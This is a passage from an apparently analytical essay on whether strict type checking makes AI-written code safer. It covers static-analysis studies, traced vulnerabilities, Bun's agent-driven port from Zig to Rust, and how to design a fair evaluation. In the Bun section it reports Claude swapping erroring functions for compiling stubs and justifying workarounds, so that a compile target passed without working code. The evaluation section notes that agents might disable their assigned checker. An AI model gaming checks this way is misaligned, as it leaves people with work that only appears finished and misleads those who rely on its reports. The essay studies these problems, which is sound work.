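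The agent program changed on the same day as the model, and the codebase was about 90,000 lines larger by then. GLM may also know TypeScript better than Python, in which case a benefit of the model's training would be wrongly attributed to the compiler.

The team ran the type checker mypy on its Python projects before any code could leave a developer's machine. The study therefore compares two checked languages, though the agent probably encountered the other language's compiler more often than mypy. One of the study's sample defects is a missing type annotation that mypy reported. The developer added the annotation in a separate commit, which the study counted as a fix, so using a type checker made Python look worse in this case.

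The researchers also counted commits on every branch, including repairs made before a colleague had reviewed the change. Some of these fixes therefore repaired faults that never reached the shared code and were more like compiler errors than bugs found later. If the researchers are right that TypeScript's checks moved some repairs to before the commit, the language would be more pleasant to work in with a weak model. But a mistake repaired just after a commit does users as little harm as one repaired just before it.

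### Making warnings comparable

Other researchers have studied larger samples than one developer's history. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared more than 500,000 functions in Python and Java. They took functions that people had written for public projects and had three AI models each write a version from the function's description. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds C and covers 787,562 functions. Every human function has an AI counterpart with the same purpose, so both groups cover the same kinds of task.

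Because no single linter covers all three languages, the researchers used Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C. They assigned each of the tools' 834 rules to one of six defect types according to the repair it calls for. For example, a Pylint warning about a variable used before it has a value counts as an "assignment" defect, and a PMD warning about too many branches counts as an "algorithm" defect. They also ran Semgrep to look for insecure patterns. Its rules are already labelled with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of security weaknesses.

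Shared categories make the kinds of warning comparable across languages, but not the amounts. The "interface" category has 113 rules in Python and 12 in Java, and the category for timing faults has one rule in Python and 19 in C. The same category can also cover different problems. Most "interface" warnings about human-written C come from a rule against functions with two neighbouring inputs of the same type, which a caller might swap by accident. Many functions in C's standard library have such inputs. In Python, most "interface" warnings are about code that uses a part of an object whose name starts with an underscore, which marks it as internal. The researchers say that totals for different languages can't be compared.

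Comparing AI code with human code within each language is more reliable, since the same rules apply to both. The table shows the share of functions with at least one Semgrep warning.

| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI model | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

AI-written code does worst relative to human-written code in Java, even though Java has strict types. But 62% of DeepSeek-Coder's Java warnings were about private information written to logs and debugging code left in place, which any type system allows. The researchers also analysed each function on its own, without building it into a program, so Java's type checker never ran and the comparison shows only what models write before a guardrail acts on it.

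The models are also old, and the ranking of languages changes with the model. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 600 tasks, 200 in each language, on which the older models had done badly. Semgrep flagged 28.0% of its Python functions, against 15.5% of the human ones. In Java the figures were 16.0% and 12.5%, and in C 46.5% and 40.0%. The widest gap is now in Python. These tasks are harder than typical code, so the selection may partly explain the shift, but a result for Java that depends this much on the model is not good evidence about the language itself.

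### How many warnings are real

Neither paper measures how many of its warnings point to genuine faults. The researchers checked a random sample of warnings and found no rule that misfired systematically, but they say this is not an estimate of how many warnings are genuine. They mainly argue that false alarms cancel out because the same tool checks both authors' code.

Comparing warning counts works only if a rule's warnings are wrong equally often for human and AI code. Suppose a rule flags 100 human functions and 50 AI ones, and that 10 of the human warnings and 25 of the AI warnings are real. The AI code has more faults, although it has half the warnings. The Python rule about underscores shows how this could happen. It produced 202,259 warnings about human code, 47% of the human total, and only about 7,000 about the OpenAI model's code. People who work inside a large project often use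 its internal parts on purpose. A model that writes one function from a description has no surrounding project, so it has little opportunity to do the same.

Missing code distorts the comparison in the models' favour. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, which leaves less code to trigger warnings. In C, 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder's answers were empty or too malformed for the tools to read, so Semgrep could not flag them. Semgrep gave human-written C 13,565 high-severity warnings, mostly for possible buffer overflows, and gave each of the three models' C between 5,941 and 11,491. It is therefore unclear whether the models write safer C than people do or get fewer warnings because they write less code.

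### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

A published vulnerability is better evidence than a warning, because somebody has usually confirmed that the fault exists. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* collects vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. ("Vibe coding" means letting an AI write software with little checking.) The project works like this, according to Georgia Tech SSLab:

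1. Collect advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities, and find the commit that fixed each one.
2. Use `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to trace the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced the fault.
3. Search that commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address.
4. Have a language model discard the cases where the AI commit clearly had nothing to do with the fault. About 80% of the cases it keeps are correct.
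5. Have an AI agent study the project's history and decide whether the AI-written code helped to cause the vulnerability.

Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, this process found 78 vulnerabilities, 43 of them rated high or critical. The lab had scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% (about 11,200) came with a fix to trace. The 78 vulnerabilities are 0.2% of the advisories scanned and 0.7% of those with a fix, but neither figure is the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, explains in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the lab could not detect AI involvement in the remaining cases. Zhao's example is OpenClaw, an AI agent program that has more than 300 advisories and seems to be largely AI-written. Most traces of the tools are gone from its history, and the lab could confirm about 20 cases.

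Tracing also works less well when the fault is missing code, because `git blame` only shows who wrote lines that exist. If an agent forgets to check that an order belongs to the customer who cancels it, the repair adds a new line, and the researchers have to infer from the surrounding code who should have written it. The record may therefore miss more of these faults than of those a compiler catches.

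### Commits that don't show who wrote them

The Radar relies entirely on optional markers left by tools or people. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) measures how common these markers are in the projects behind the most widely used open-source packages. Of nearly 590,000 commits in the year to 29 July 2026, 2.9% had an explicit marker. The monthly rate rose from 0.5% in August 2025 to 5.3% in July 2026. Two months later, by GitHub's count, agents drafted more than 40% of pull requests across the whole site. Maintainers of widely used packages may be more cautious about AI than those of the average project, but this is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

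Other signs suggest that a lot of agent use is unmarked. The scan found 353 projects that contain instructions for coding agents, and 125 of them had no marked commits all year. Amplifying lists 12 coding tools that work under the developer's own name and leave nothing that a public search can find. The "Assisted-By" marker can also mislead because it credits human helpers too, so the scan had to check that each name belonged to an AI.

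Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the Radar's monthly count of vulnerabilities rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, nearly a sixfold increase. Over the same months, commits in critical packages that name Claude Code as co-author rose from 325 to 753 to 2,037, slightly more than a sixfold increase. The two counts cover different projects, and vulnerabilities are usually found some time after the code is written, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the growth in code marked as AI-written would be enough to produce the rise in vulnerabilities, even if the code were no worse than before.

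### Can the record be split by language?

The Radar gives a language for every entry. Of the ten newest entries in March 2026, seven were in TypeScript and one each in JavaScript, Go and C/C++. Five of the seven TypeScript entries concern OpenClaw, so the count mostly reflects one popular project and is weak evidence about TypeScript itself.

A fair comparison needs a rate, such as vulnerabilities per thousand AI-written commits in each language, but nobody knows how many commits are AI-written. Commits marked as AI-written are a poor substitute because marking varies between language communities. The marked share was 3.7% in npm, the collection of JavaScript and TypeScript packages, 2.6% in Python's collection and 2.0% in Rust's. It was 6.8% for C# and its relatives, but about 96% of those markers came from Microsoft's own projects, and without them the share falls to 0.9%. Because npm combines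 TypeScript and JavaScript, these figures can't be used to compare the two, which is the most important comparison for type checking. People may also look for vulnerabilities more closely in some languages' code than in others, as they do with `unsafe` blocks in Rust.

The counts are also small. The scan found roughly 3,250 marked commits in npm packages, 3,200 in Python and 600 in Rust. If the Radar's 78 vulnerabilities had come only from these three groups, in proportion to their marked commits, about 7 would be in Rust. If Rust halved the rate, the expected count would be 3 or 4. But a count of 3 or fewer would also occur about one time in ten if Rust made no difference.

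One TypeScript entry is a fault in OpenClaw. The program keeps a list of approved users by ID but compares it with display names, so an attacker can choose a display name that matches an approved ID. TypeScript's checker accepts the comparison because both are text. A designer could have given IDs their own type, as with `OwnedOrder` in the online shop. The other TypeScript entries include an approval list that lets everyone in when it is empty, a file path that leads outside its folder, and a document that exhausts the computer's memory when the program unpacks it. The entry in C or C++ concerns an attacker with physical access who disturbs a chip while it computes an encryption key, which is not a memory-safety error either.

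Researchers can also trace each entry to the commit that introduced the fault, so they could run a strict type checker on that code to see whether it catches the vulnerability. It would probably catch none of the seven in TypeScript.

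## Bun's AI-written port from Zig to Rust

Unlike vulnerability records, which mix the work of thousands of teams, Bun is a single program. It moved from Zig to Rust in 11 days, and anyone can still run the last Zig version next to the new one. Bun is the largest public before-and-after example of a move to a stricter language, although much else changed too.

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside the browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language where programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, Claude agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the fullest account. Sumner works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so he had reasons to want the port to look good.

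### Why Bun left Zig

Bun passes data between garbage-collected JavaScript and code that manages its own memory. Programmers who get this wrong use memory after freeing it, free it twice, or never free it. A planning document from the Bun project, quoted in the Rust forum thread *TWiR quote of the week*, sorts 150 recent changes. It classifies 108 as memory safety or close to it, and estimates that 75 "would not compile" in a language with protections like Rust's.

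That is half of all changes, compared with the 15% of JavaScript bugs that Gao, Bird and Barr found a type checker would catch. A higher share is plausible for a program that manages so much memory by hand. But the document is an argument for the port, and its figures seem to be judgements, whereas Gao, Bird and Barr ran a type checker on every bug.

The wording also overstates what a compiler does. About a third of the 150 changes fixed code that didn't free something after an error, and the Rust compiler accepts programs that leak memory. Rust makes leaks rarer through `Drop`, cleanup code that runs automatically when a value goes out of scope. In Zig, the programmer has to request cleanup with the keyword `defer` in each place it is needed, and it is easy to miss one.

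### Eleven days of translation

Sumner wanted a mechanical port that kept Bun's structure and behaviour, with improvements to come later. The work went like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 Zig files. Two separate Claude sessions reviewed each translation and another applied their corrections. None of the code worked yet.
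3. The agents sorted about 16,000 compiler errors by file and worked through them.
4. They got the program to start, then ran Bun's test suite and repaired failures until every test passed on every platform.

The test suite is in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions of Bun. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks. In the first two days of full runs, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and puts the cost at $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He merged the port on 14 May. Five days earlier he had written that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out", according to *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* (Anderson, 2026).

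The compiler errors gave the agents a long list of small, specific tasks, which suits dozens of agents working in parallel. The number of errors, 16,000, doesn't measure how many bugs the compiler prevented, because the errors appeared after the agents moved code to split the program into about 100 packages, and many probably concerned names and types that no longer matched.

The error count can also fall without the code improving. When Sumner asked for packages that compiled, Claude replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but do no work. This evades the compiler much as a cast to `any` does. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and Claude stopped doing this within a few hours.

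Tests catch a stub only if some test depends on the missing function. Three weeks after the merge, in *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (Sumner, 2026), the team worked through 2,327 notes that the port had left in the code. About 495 of them led to a code fix or a check that the agents had put off. Before one of these fixes, a function for opening web pages didn't launch the program that opens them, yet the whole test suite had apparently passed.

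### What improved, and what the port copied

By July, Sumner had counted 128 bugs that users could reproduce in version 1.3.14, the last Zig version, but not in the Rust version. They range from crashes to help text in the wrong colour. He also reports 19 known regressions, things that worked until the port broke them, and says the team has fixed them all.

One cannot simply subtract 19 from 128, because users had years to find bugs in the Zig version but only eight weeks to find regressions, mostly in test releases. A total of 128 is also modest by Bun's recent standards. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) lists fixes for 202 issues only 15 days after version 1.4.0, and both versions are in Rust.

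The most striking result comes from a test that bundled the same project 2,000 times in one process. The Zig version used 1,914 MB of memory after 500 builds and 6,745 MB after 2,000, a leak of about 3.2 MB per build. The Rust version used 526 MB after 500 builds and levelled off at 609 MB. The team's earlier attempt to repair such leaks in Zig is some direct evidence that the language mattered. They did not merge it because, without `Drop`, they were less confident that it was right. However, they found the leaks with a better detector, which would have found them in Zig too.

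A faithful port also copies the old program's mistakes. In CSS, `italic small-caps 16px serif` is a valid font description. Bun's Zig code was supposed to look for a setting like `small-caps` if it had not found one yet, but the condition was inverted, so it never looked. The agent that translated this code kept the condition and left a comment saying it was probably wrong. The types are correct in both languages, so Rust's compiler raised no error. An AI reviewer pointed out the mistake again in June. Most of Bun's logic errors probably survived the port in the same way.

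### Two regressions

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A good example involves an assertion, which is a check that stops the program if something that should always be true is false. Simplified, the two versions were:

```
Zig:    assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:   debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

`insertStale` adds a file to the records that Bun's development server uses to refresh a web page while a programmer edits it. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program has to run `insertStale` to get the value it passes to `assert`. In Rust, `debug_assert!` runs only in debug builds, which programmers use during development. The compiler removes it and everything inside its brackets from release builds.

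The file therefore never reached the records in release builds, and refreshing broke for some projects that use React, a popular library for building web pages. Debug builds worked normally. The Rust version is well typed with or without the line, so no type rule could have caught the bug. A linter could warn about assertions that change data, but that is a check on coding practice that someone has to think of and turn on.

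The other regression is partly a success for Rust, though it looks like a failure. Bun keeps long filenames in a list that grows in blocks, and it tracks the blocks in an array with room for 4,095 entries. In Zig each block held 2,048 names, so the list could hold about 8.4 million. An agent had left a temporary block size of 64 in the Rust version, which cut the limit to 270,272 names, fewer than some real projects have.

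The old code also had an off-by-one error that could make it try to use entry 4,095 of an array whose entries run from 0 to 4,094. Hardly anyone would have reached that entry in the Zig version, since it takes 8.4 million long filenames, but with the smaller blocks, ordinary projects reached it. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version had no bounds checks and would have written past the end of the array. Rust checked the position and stopped the program.

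Users saw a crash where Bun had worked before, so this counts as a regression, though a security reviewer would call it an improvement. Zig also checks bounds when the team builds the program in `ReleaseSafe` mode, which Bun already did on Windows. The bounds check is therefore at least as much evidence for that build setting as for Rust.

Another regression followed the same pattern. When text in a certain format had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last byte, but a Rust library function used in the port stopped the whole program. The team changed the port to ignore the byte again.

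### What else changed at the same time

A before-and-after comparison of Bun can't separate the effect of Rust from everything else that changed around the port. A lot changed, and most of it would have been possible without Rust.

| Change | What it can improve by itself | Possible with Zig? |
|---|---|---|
| A leak detector that covers all memory outside JavaScript's own | Memory leaks | Yes. The team already ran a similar tool for illegal memory accesses |
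| Constant fuzzing of every parser | Crashes on strange input | Yes |
| 11 rounds of security review by AI | Vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Bounds checks in release builds on macOS and Linux | Corrupted memory | Yes, with `ReleaseSafe` |
| A different memory allocator for the JavaScript engine | Memory use | Yes, since the engine is in C++ |

Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Bun's new fuzzers had run its parsers 100 billion times by July, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. Two days after the merge, the team hardened the code against 36 security weaknesses in one day, according to the changelog summary *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026). Some of these weaknesses may have been in the Zig code for years, and others may have arrived with the port.

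Suppose that, of the 128 fixed bugs, 40 disappeared because Rust cleans up memory automatically, the new detector found 50, and reviewers found 38. A Zig version with the same detector and reviewers would also have fixed 88 of the bugs, so only the other 40 could be attributed to Rust. The real split is unknown. To work it out, someone would have to check how the team found each bug and whether the fix depended on a feature of Rust.

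Bun's memory savings have the same problem. In its post on the 1.4 release, Bun (2026) reports that a test server's peak memory fell from 233 MB to 120 MB, and describes the new allocator in the same passage. The team was also fixing memory bugs at a good pace in Zig. *Security fixes plus Bun.Image lands* (2026) describes a batch of these fixes on 3 May, the day the port began.

### Sumner's case and Kelley's reply

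Sumner's argument is mainly about when memory mistakes are found. A compiler finds them while the programmer or agent is still writing, a sanitizer when a test runs the faulty line, and fuzzing after the code has been merged. Bun could have enforced stricter habits in Zig through a style guide, but that depends on reviewers noticing every lapse. He doesn't blame Zig, and says other Zig projects don't have Bun's bugs because few of them mix garbage collection with manual memory management.

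Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He objects that Sumner offers a false choice between a style guide and a language feature, because the main way to remove bugs is "by dedicating engineering resources to it". His example is TigerBeetle, a database whose programmers took the time to find and fix the bugs in their Zig code. He thinks Bun's team raced from feature to feature instead. Kelley has interests of his own. Bun used to donate $60,000 a year to the foundation behind Zig, the donations stopped after Anthropic bought Bun, and a public departure is awkward for any language.

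Kelley also asks how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code could be good enough to justify accepting a million lines that nobody had reviewed. This is a strong point, though Sumner would dispute "nobody", since he read a lot of the code himself and other Claude sessions reviewed all of it. The suite can show that the port preserved the behavior it tests, but it can't find old bugs that no test covers, and the 19 regressions show that it also missed new ones.

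Sumner writes that Bun was already fuzzing its Zig code around the clock, but Kelley says the whole Bun team told him in calls that they were not fuzzing anything. If Kelley is right, the team added even more testing alongside the port than Sumner's account suggests, and the language deserves less of the credit.

Both could be right on the main question, because a compiler can save work that could also be done without it. To compare the two approaches, we would need to know how many bugs the same effort would have removed from the Zig version, and nobody tried. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) favors Rust for its early feedback, but notes that the Zig code could also have been aggressively restructured and that we don't know which would have been cheaper. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to go on fixing bugs one at a time. That may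 be true of his team, but it compares Rust plus $165,000 of agents' work with Zig and no such budget.

The nearest thing to a control group is Buz, a Zig fork of Bun maintained by outside developers, but it is a poor one so far. It doesn't yet pass Bun's full test suite, it contains known, unpatched vulnerabilities, and its developers warn against using it in production.

### What an unsafe count measures

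Critics of the port often cite its `unsafe` blocks. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen takes their number as a sign that the port did not deliver the memory safety it promised. A text search finds every `unsafe` in a few seconds. In July, Sumner counted about 13,000 uses covering 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or 3.5% ("about 4%" in his words).

Android's Rust has a similar share of unsafe code and very few known memory bugs. But Google's engineers wrote it directly in Rust, usually with the unsafe code behind a small interface, while Bun's agents translated Zig file by file and kept its pointers.

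An AI-generated audit that Bun (2026) published on 21 May sorts 13,365 `unsafe` blocks by what it would take to remove them. About 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay, many of them because they call C or C++. The audit also compares Bun with other Rust programs that run JavaScript, with the caveat that the density of `unsafe` code mostly reflects how closely the code is tied to a C library. Deno, a rival of Bun, keeps its connection to the JavaScript engine in a separate package, so most of its `unsafe` code is there.

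The more serious problem is that `unsafe` code can cause faults outside its own block. On 15 May, the day after the merge, someone opened issue 30719 in Bun's repository, complaining in the title that the code "fails even the most basic miri checks, allows for UB in safe rust" (wiggels-dev, *The day AI wrote a million lines of Rust*, 2026). UB is undefined behaviour, and Miri is a Rust project tool that runs a program and reports `unsafe` code that breaks its own safety requirements.

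Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the example in the issue, which uses a type called `PathString` that stores the location of a file path in memory:

1. The program puts a path in memory and creates a `PathString` that points to it.
2. The program frees the memory.
3. The program asks the `PathString` for its text and receives a reference to the freed memory.

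Rust's compiler normally rejects this, because it tracks how long each reference stays valid. The function that creates a `PathString` discarded that information, so the compiler could no longer connect the two. A caller could go through all three steps without writing `unsafe`. The issue shows that a program could misuse `PathString` this way, not that Bun does. Still, "96% safe" does not mean "96% free of memory bugs".

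According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the proposed repair was to mark the function itself as `unsafe`. Every caller then has to write `unsafe` too and take responsibility for keeping the memory alive. If 50 places in the program call the function, the repair can add 50 uses of `unsafe` to the count, even though the code now labels its risks more accurately. An agent could also lower the count without making anything safer by hiding an `unsafe` block inside a function that looks safe. Bun's audit doesn't count such wrappers as repairs. Its first step is to fix the safe functions that are wrong today, which doesn't change the number of `unsafe` blocks.

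A count of safe functions that can cause undefined behaviour would be a better proxy, but someone has to find a way to trigger it in each one. In June, the AI reviewer was still finding such functions. It flagged a buffer that presented unwritten memory as initialized values, a problem that a code comment already described.

An `unsafe` count also leaves out code in other languages. About 20% of Bun's code is C++, and Bun also includes several C and C++ libraries. If the rest were all Rust and 3.5% of its lines were in `unsafe` blocks, the Rust compiler would fully check only about 77% of the code that Bun's own team maintains. In October 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Google's C decoder for Brotli, a compression format for web pages. Specially made data can cause the decoder to write past the end of a buffer. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun*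 (2026) lists Bun 1.4.3 and earlier as vulnerable, months after the port.

Despite these faults, the count is useful within a project. Zig, like C, has no `unsafe` keyword, so nobody could search Bun's old code for the places where memory safety depended on the programmer. The team now has a list of those places and can work through it.

### Since the release

Bun 1.4 came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge and six weeks after the date Sumner first announced. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's coding bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, and guessed that the true cost was nearer $800,000 than $165,000. His estimate assumes spending of $10,000 a day, which nobody has confirmed, and some of the work went into new features. But given the long wait for a release, he is surely right that the 11-day figure leaves out much of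 the effort.

Bun 1.4 fixes over 2,900 issues, 1.4.1 another 202 and 1.4.3, from October, another 166. These counts mainly measure how much work Bun's agents did. According to Piirainen, the bot made 15,800 commits in one month and Sumner made 790. A researcher who counted bug fixes as a sign of defects, as Ray and colleagues did, would conclude that Bun got much worse after moving to Rust, while one who counted them as an achievement would conclude the opposite.

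Reports from users don't separate the causes either. *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a post on the Japanese engineering blog エンジニアノート, describes running the same code on versions 1.3.14 and 1.4.4 and lists four things that broke. One was a function that Node.js, the older program whose behaviour Bun imitates, had removed. Another was a settings file with missing quotation marks, which the older version of Bun had tolerated. These look like deliberate changes rather than porting mistakes, but a before-and-after count of broken projects would include them as failures of the Rust port.

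Some signs are encouraging. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) describes how the hosting company Trigger.dev moved its Bun service to 1.4.4 at the end of October. Nothing in the public record suggests a disaster. But nobody seems to have published how often memory bugs turn up in the new code, which would test Sumner's case most directly. Repeating the planning document's exercise on 150 recent changes would be a start, though the share of memory bugs would also fall if the bot submitted more changes of other kinds.

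### Ports that have to match exactly

Ladybird, a new web browser, went through a similar port on a smaller scale. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how Kling used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust in roughly two weeks. This part reads a program and turns it into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine runs. Kling required the Rust version's bytecode to match the C++ version's byte for byte. He also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script.

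An exact comparison is a much stricter test than Bun's because it catches any difference on any input tested, whereas an ordinary test checks only what its author thought of. An exact comparison would have caught an agent quietly "correcting" Bun's font mistake, and it would have caught a stub as soon as any script needed the missing function.

Kling found no regressions in more than 65,000 tests, but this is less impressive because the port was small. Bun had 19 known regressions in about 780,000 lines of Rust. At that rate, a 25,000-line port would have about 0.6 regressions on average and about a 55% chance (e^(−0.6)) of having none, even without the stricter test.

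Exact comparison suits code that turns one input into one output, but much of Bun deals with networks, timers and files, where two correct runs can differ. Bun's team has since adopted a similar method for the parts that do fit. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) describes a port of TypeScript's type checker that had to report the same errors as the original, down to the line and column, on 72 open-source projects that the team had deliberately misconfigured.

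Google has used AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust, with the aim of reducing memory-safety vulnerabilities (*Scaling Memory Safety*). The two versions are easy to compare exactly, because both can decode the same images and a program can compare the pixels. But matching the original on ordinary images shows only that the port didn't make decoding worse. The benefit should appear on malformed files, such as an image whose stated dimensions are too large for its data, where the C code may read past the end of a buffer and the Rust code should stop with an error.

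## How to design an evaluation that could answer the question

Bun's team changed the language, the testing and the memory allocator within a few months, and nobody gave the Zig version the same budget. Researchers can make that comparison with agents, which start each session afresh. Researchers have already tried most parts of a good design separately, but they still need to combine them and decide beforehand what would count as an answer.

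### Choosing the comparison

"Does Rust make AI-written code safer?" is too vague to test. A testable question would be: when an agent adds features to a company's web services, and every run has the same budget, how much does strict type checking change the share of runs that leave a serious error? This question specifies the agent, task, guardrail, outcome and budget, and changing any of them could change the answer.

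TypeScript's checker is easy to switch off, so it suits the core of the experiment. Four arms would separate most of what people mean by the benefit of a stricter language:

| Arm | Language | Type checking |
|---|---|---|
| A | TypeScript | Strict, and the agent sees every error |
| B | TypeScript | None. The build strips the types and runs the program |
| C | JavaScript | None, and the agent writes no types |
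| D | Rust | The ordinary Rust compiler |

Arms A and B differ only in the checker, so comparing them gives the cleanest estimate of what the guardrail does. Arms B and C differ in whether the agent writes types, and writing them may help even if nothing checks them. Arms A and D differ in their whole toolchains, including the libraries, the error messages and the model's training in each language. A team choosing a language cares most about the comparison between A and D, but that comparison can't show which part of the toolchain made the difference.

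Experimenters can also switch Zig's bounds checks, Rust's integer overflow checks and C's sanitizers on and off. They can't switch off Rust's ownership rules, so testing those requires a second language. But they can compare ordinary Rust with Rust that starts with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which makes the compiler reject `unsafe`.

An agent may leave its assigned arm. In arm B it could download the type checker, and in arm A it could turn off strict mode. The experimenter should block the download, log every command, and still count each run in the arm it was randomly assigned to, a rule medical researchers call intention to treat. Dropping the runs in which the agent disabled the checker would probably leave arm A with the easier tasks and make it look better than it is.

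### A causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each thing it affects. Drawing one before collecting data helps a researcher decide what to hold equal and what to leave alone. For languages and defects, a reasonable diagram is:

```
task difficulty   → choice of language        task difficulty   → defects
author's skill    → choice of language        author's skill    → defects
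guardrail         → mistakes rejected         → defects
language          → model's familiarity       → defects
language          → program length            ← author's skill
defects           → recorded bugs             ← habits of searching and reporting
```

Assigning the language at random prevents task difficulty and skill from influencing the choice, so neither can confound the comparison. The language can also affect defects through familiarity. Randomising can't remove that effect, but comparing arms A and B mostly does, because both use the same language.

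The last line of the diagram concerns measurement. Bogner and Merkel suggest that TypeScript projects may have looked buggier because their teams work on more complex problems or document bugs more thoroughly, though they find neither explanation fully convincing. Randomising the language would prevent differences in complexity from biasing the comparison, but the evaluation would also need to search equally hard for bugs in every arm so that differences in documentation don't affect the counts.

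Program length is the variable that most easily misleads a careful researcher. Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2023), in *Towards Causal Analysis of Empirical Software Engineering Data*, studied Google's Code Jam, an annual programming contest whose participants chose their own language. They tried to predict each person's rank in a round, using 1,896 results by 105 experienced participants who used C++, Java or Python.

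The study's best predictive model used the language, the person, the round and the total size of the code the person submitted. In that model, Python was associated with better ranks and Java with worse ones, while C++ showed no consistent link. Without size, C++ was associated with better ranks and Python with worse ones, while Java showed no consistent link. Judged only by how well it predicted ranks, the model with size was much better.

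The diagram gives a reason to prefer the model without size. The contest's rules ignore the length of a program, so size can't cause a good rank. It depends on the language, because Python programs are short, and on skill, because a strong participant solves more problems and so submits more code. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 bytes in Python and 2,000 in Java. Two people who each submitted 4,000 bytes have then solved four problems in Python and two in Java. Holding size equal compares a stronger Python programmer with a weaker Java one, and Python gets the credit. (Furia and colleagues illustrate the bias with skilled people who write shorter programs, but in their data larger submissions went with better ranks, so the number of problems solved probably matters more.)

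Neither answer is strong evidence about the languages. The researchers used 50% intervals because the effects were too small to show up consistently at 95%. On the larger model's logarithmic scale, the language estimates spanned 1.26, compared with 3.1 for the people and 5.0 for the rounds. The study is useful for showing that a model can predict better and still give the wrong answer to a causal question.

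Evaluations of guardrails can have the same problem. Vulnerability density divides by lines of code, and the language affects the number of lines. Dividing by commits is also flawed, because a compiler changes how often an agent commits. Counting serious errors per finished task avoids both problems.

### Running the arms

For each task and each model, the experimenter would do the following:

1. Create a fresh copy of the starting code, with the same task description for every arm.
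2. Start one session per arm in random order, close together in time and with the same model version.
3. Give every session the same budget and stop it when the budget runs out.
4. Save the finished code and remove anything that shows which arm it came from, as far as possible.
5. Score it with tests and attacks that the agent never had access to.
6. Repeat the whole set several times.

Randomising the order matters because a provider may change how it serves a model during the study. Repetitions are still needed when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, is set to zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents 60,000 times on 500 repair tasks from real Python projects. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical passes through the tasks, and still varied at temperature zero. Miller (2024), in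 *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study.

The equal budget addresses the objection from Kadam's reruns that a tool can look useful just because it gives the model more attempts. The agent without a checker should be free to use what it saves to write more tests or reread its code. Budgets should match between arms but not necessarily between models, which can use very different numbers of tokens. In *RUSTMIZAN* (2026), a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in Rust code, GPT 5.4 used about 20 million tokens and Qwen 3.6 Plus about 151 million for the same job. Reporting results at several budgets, with the cost in money, would show whether a checker mainly improves the code or mainly lowers the cost of getting it right.

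Two trial runs would test the experiment itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes both for a different purpose. A null test compares an arm with itself, so any "effect" comes from noise or a fault in the scoring. A positive control introduces a known difference, which here could mean adding type errors to finished programs to see whether the hidden tests detect them.

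The same paper fixes its equivalence bounds in advance, meaning the range of differences within which two conditions count as the same. A guardrail experiment needs such bounds too. An interval estimate of the difference that lies entirely within them, say between minus one and plus one percentage point, would be evidence that the conditions are equivalent, whereas the lack of a significant difference is not.

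### Tests the agent cannot run

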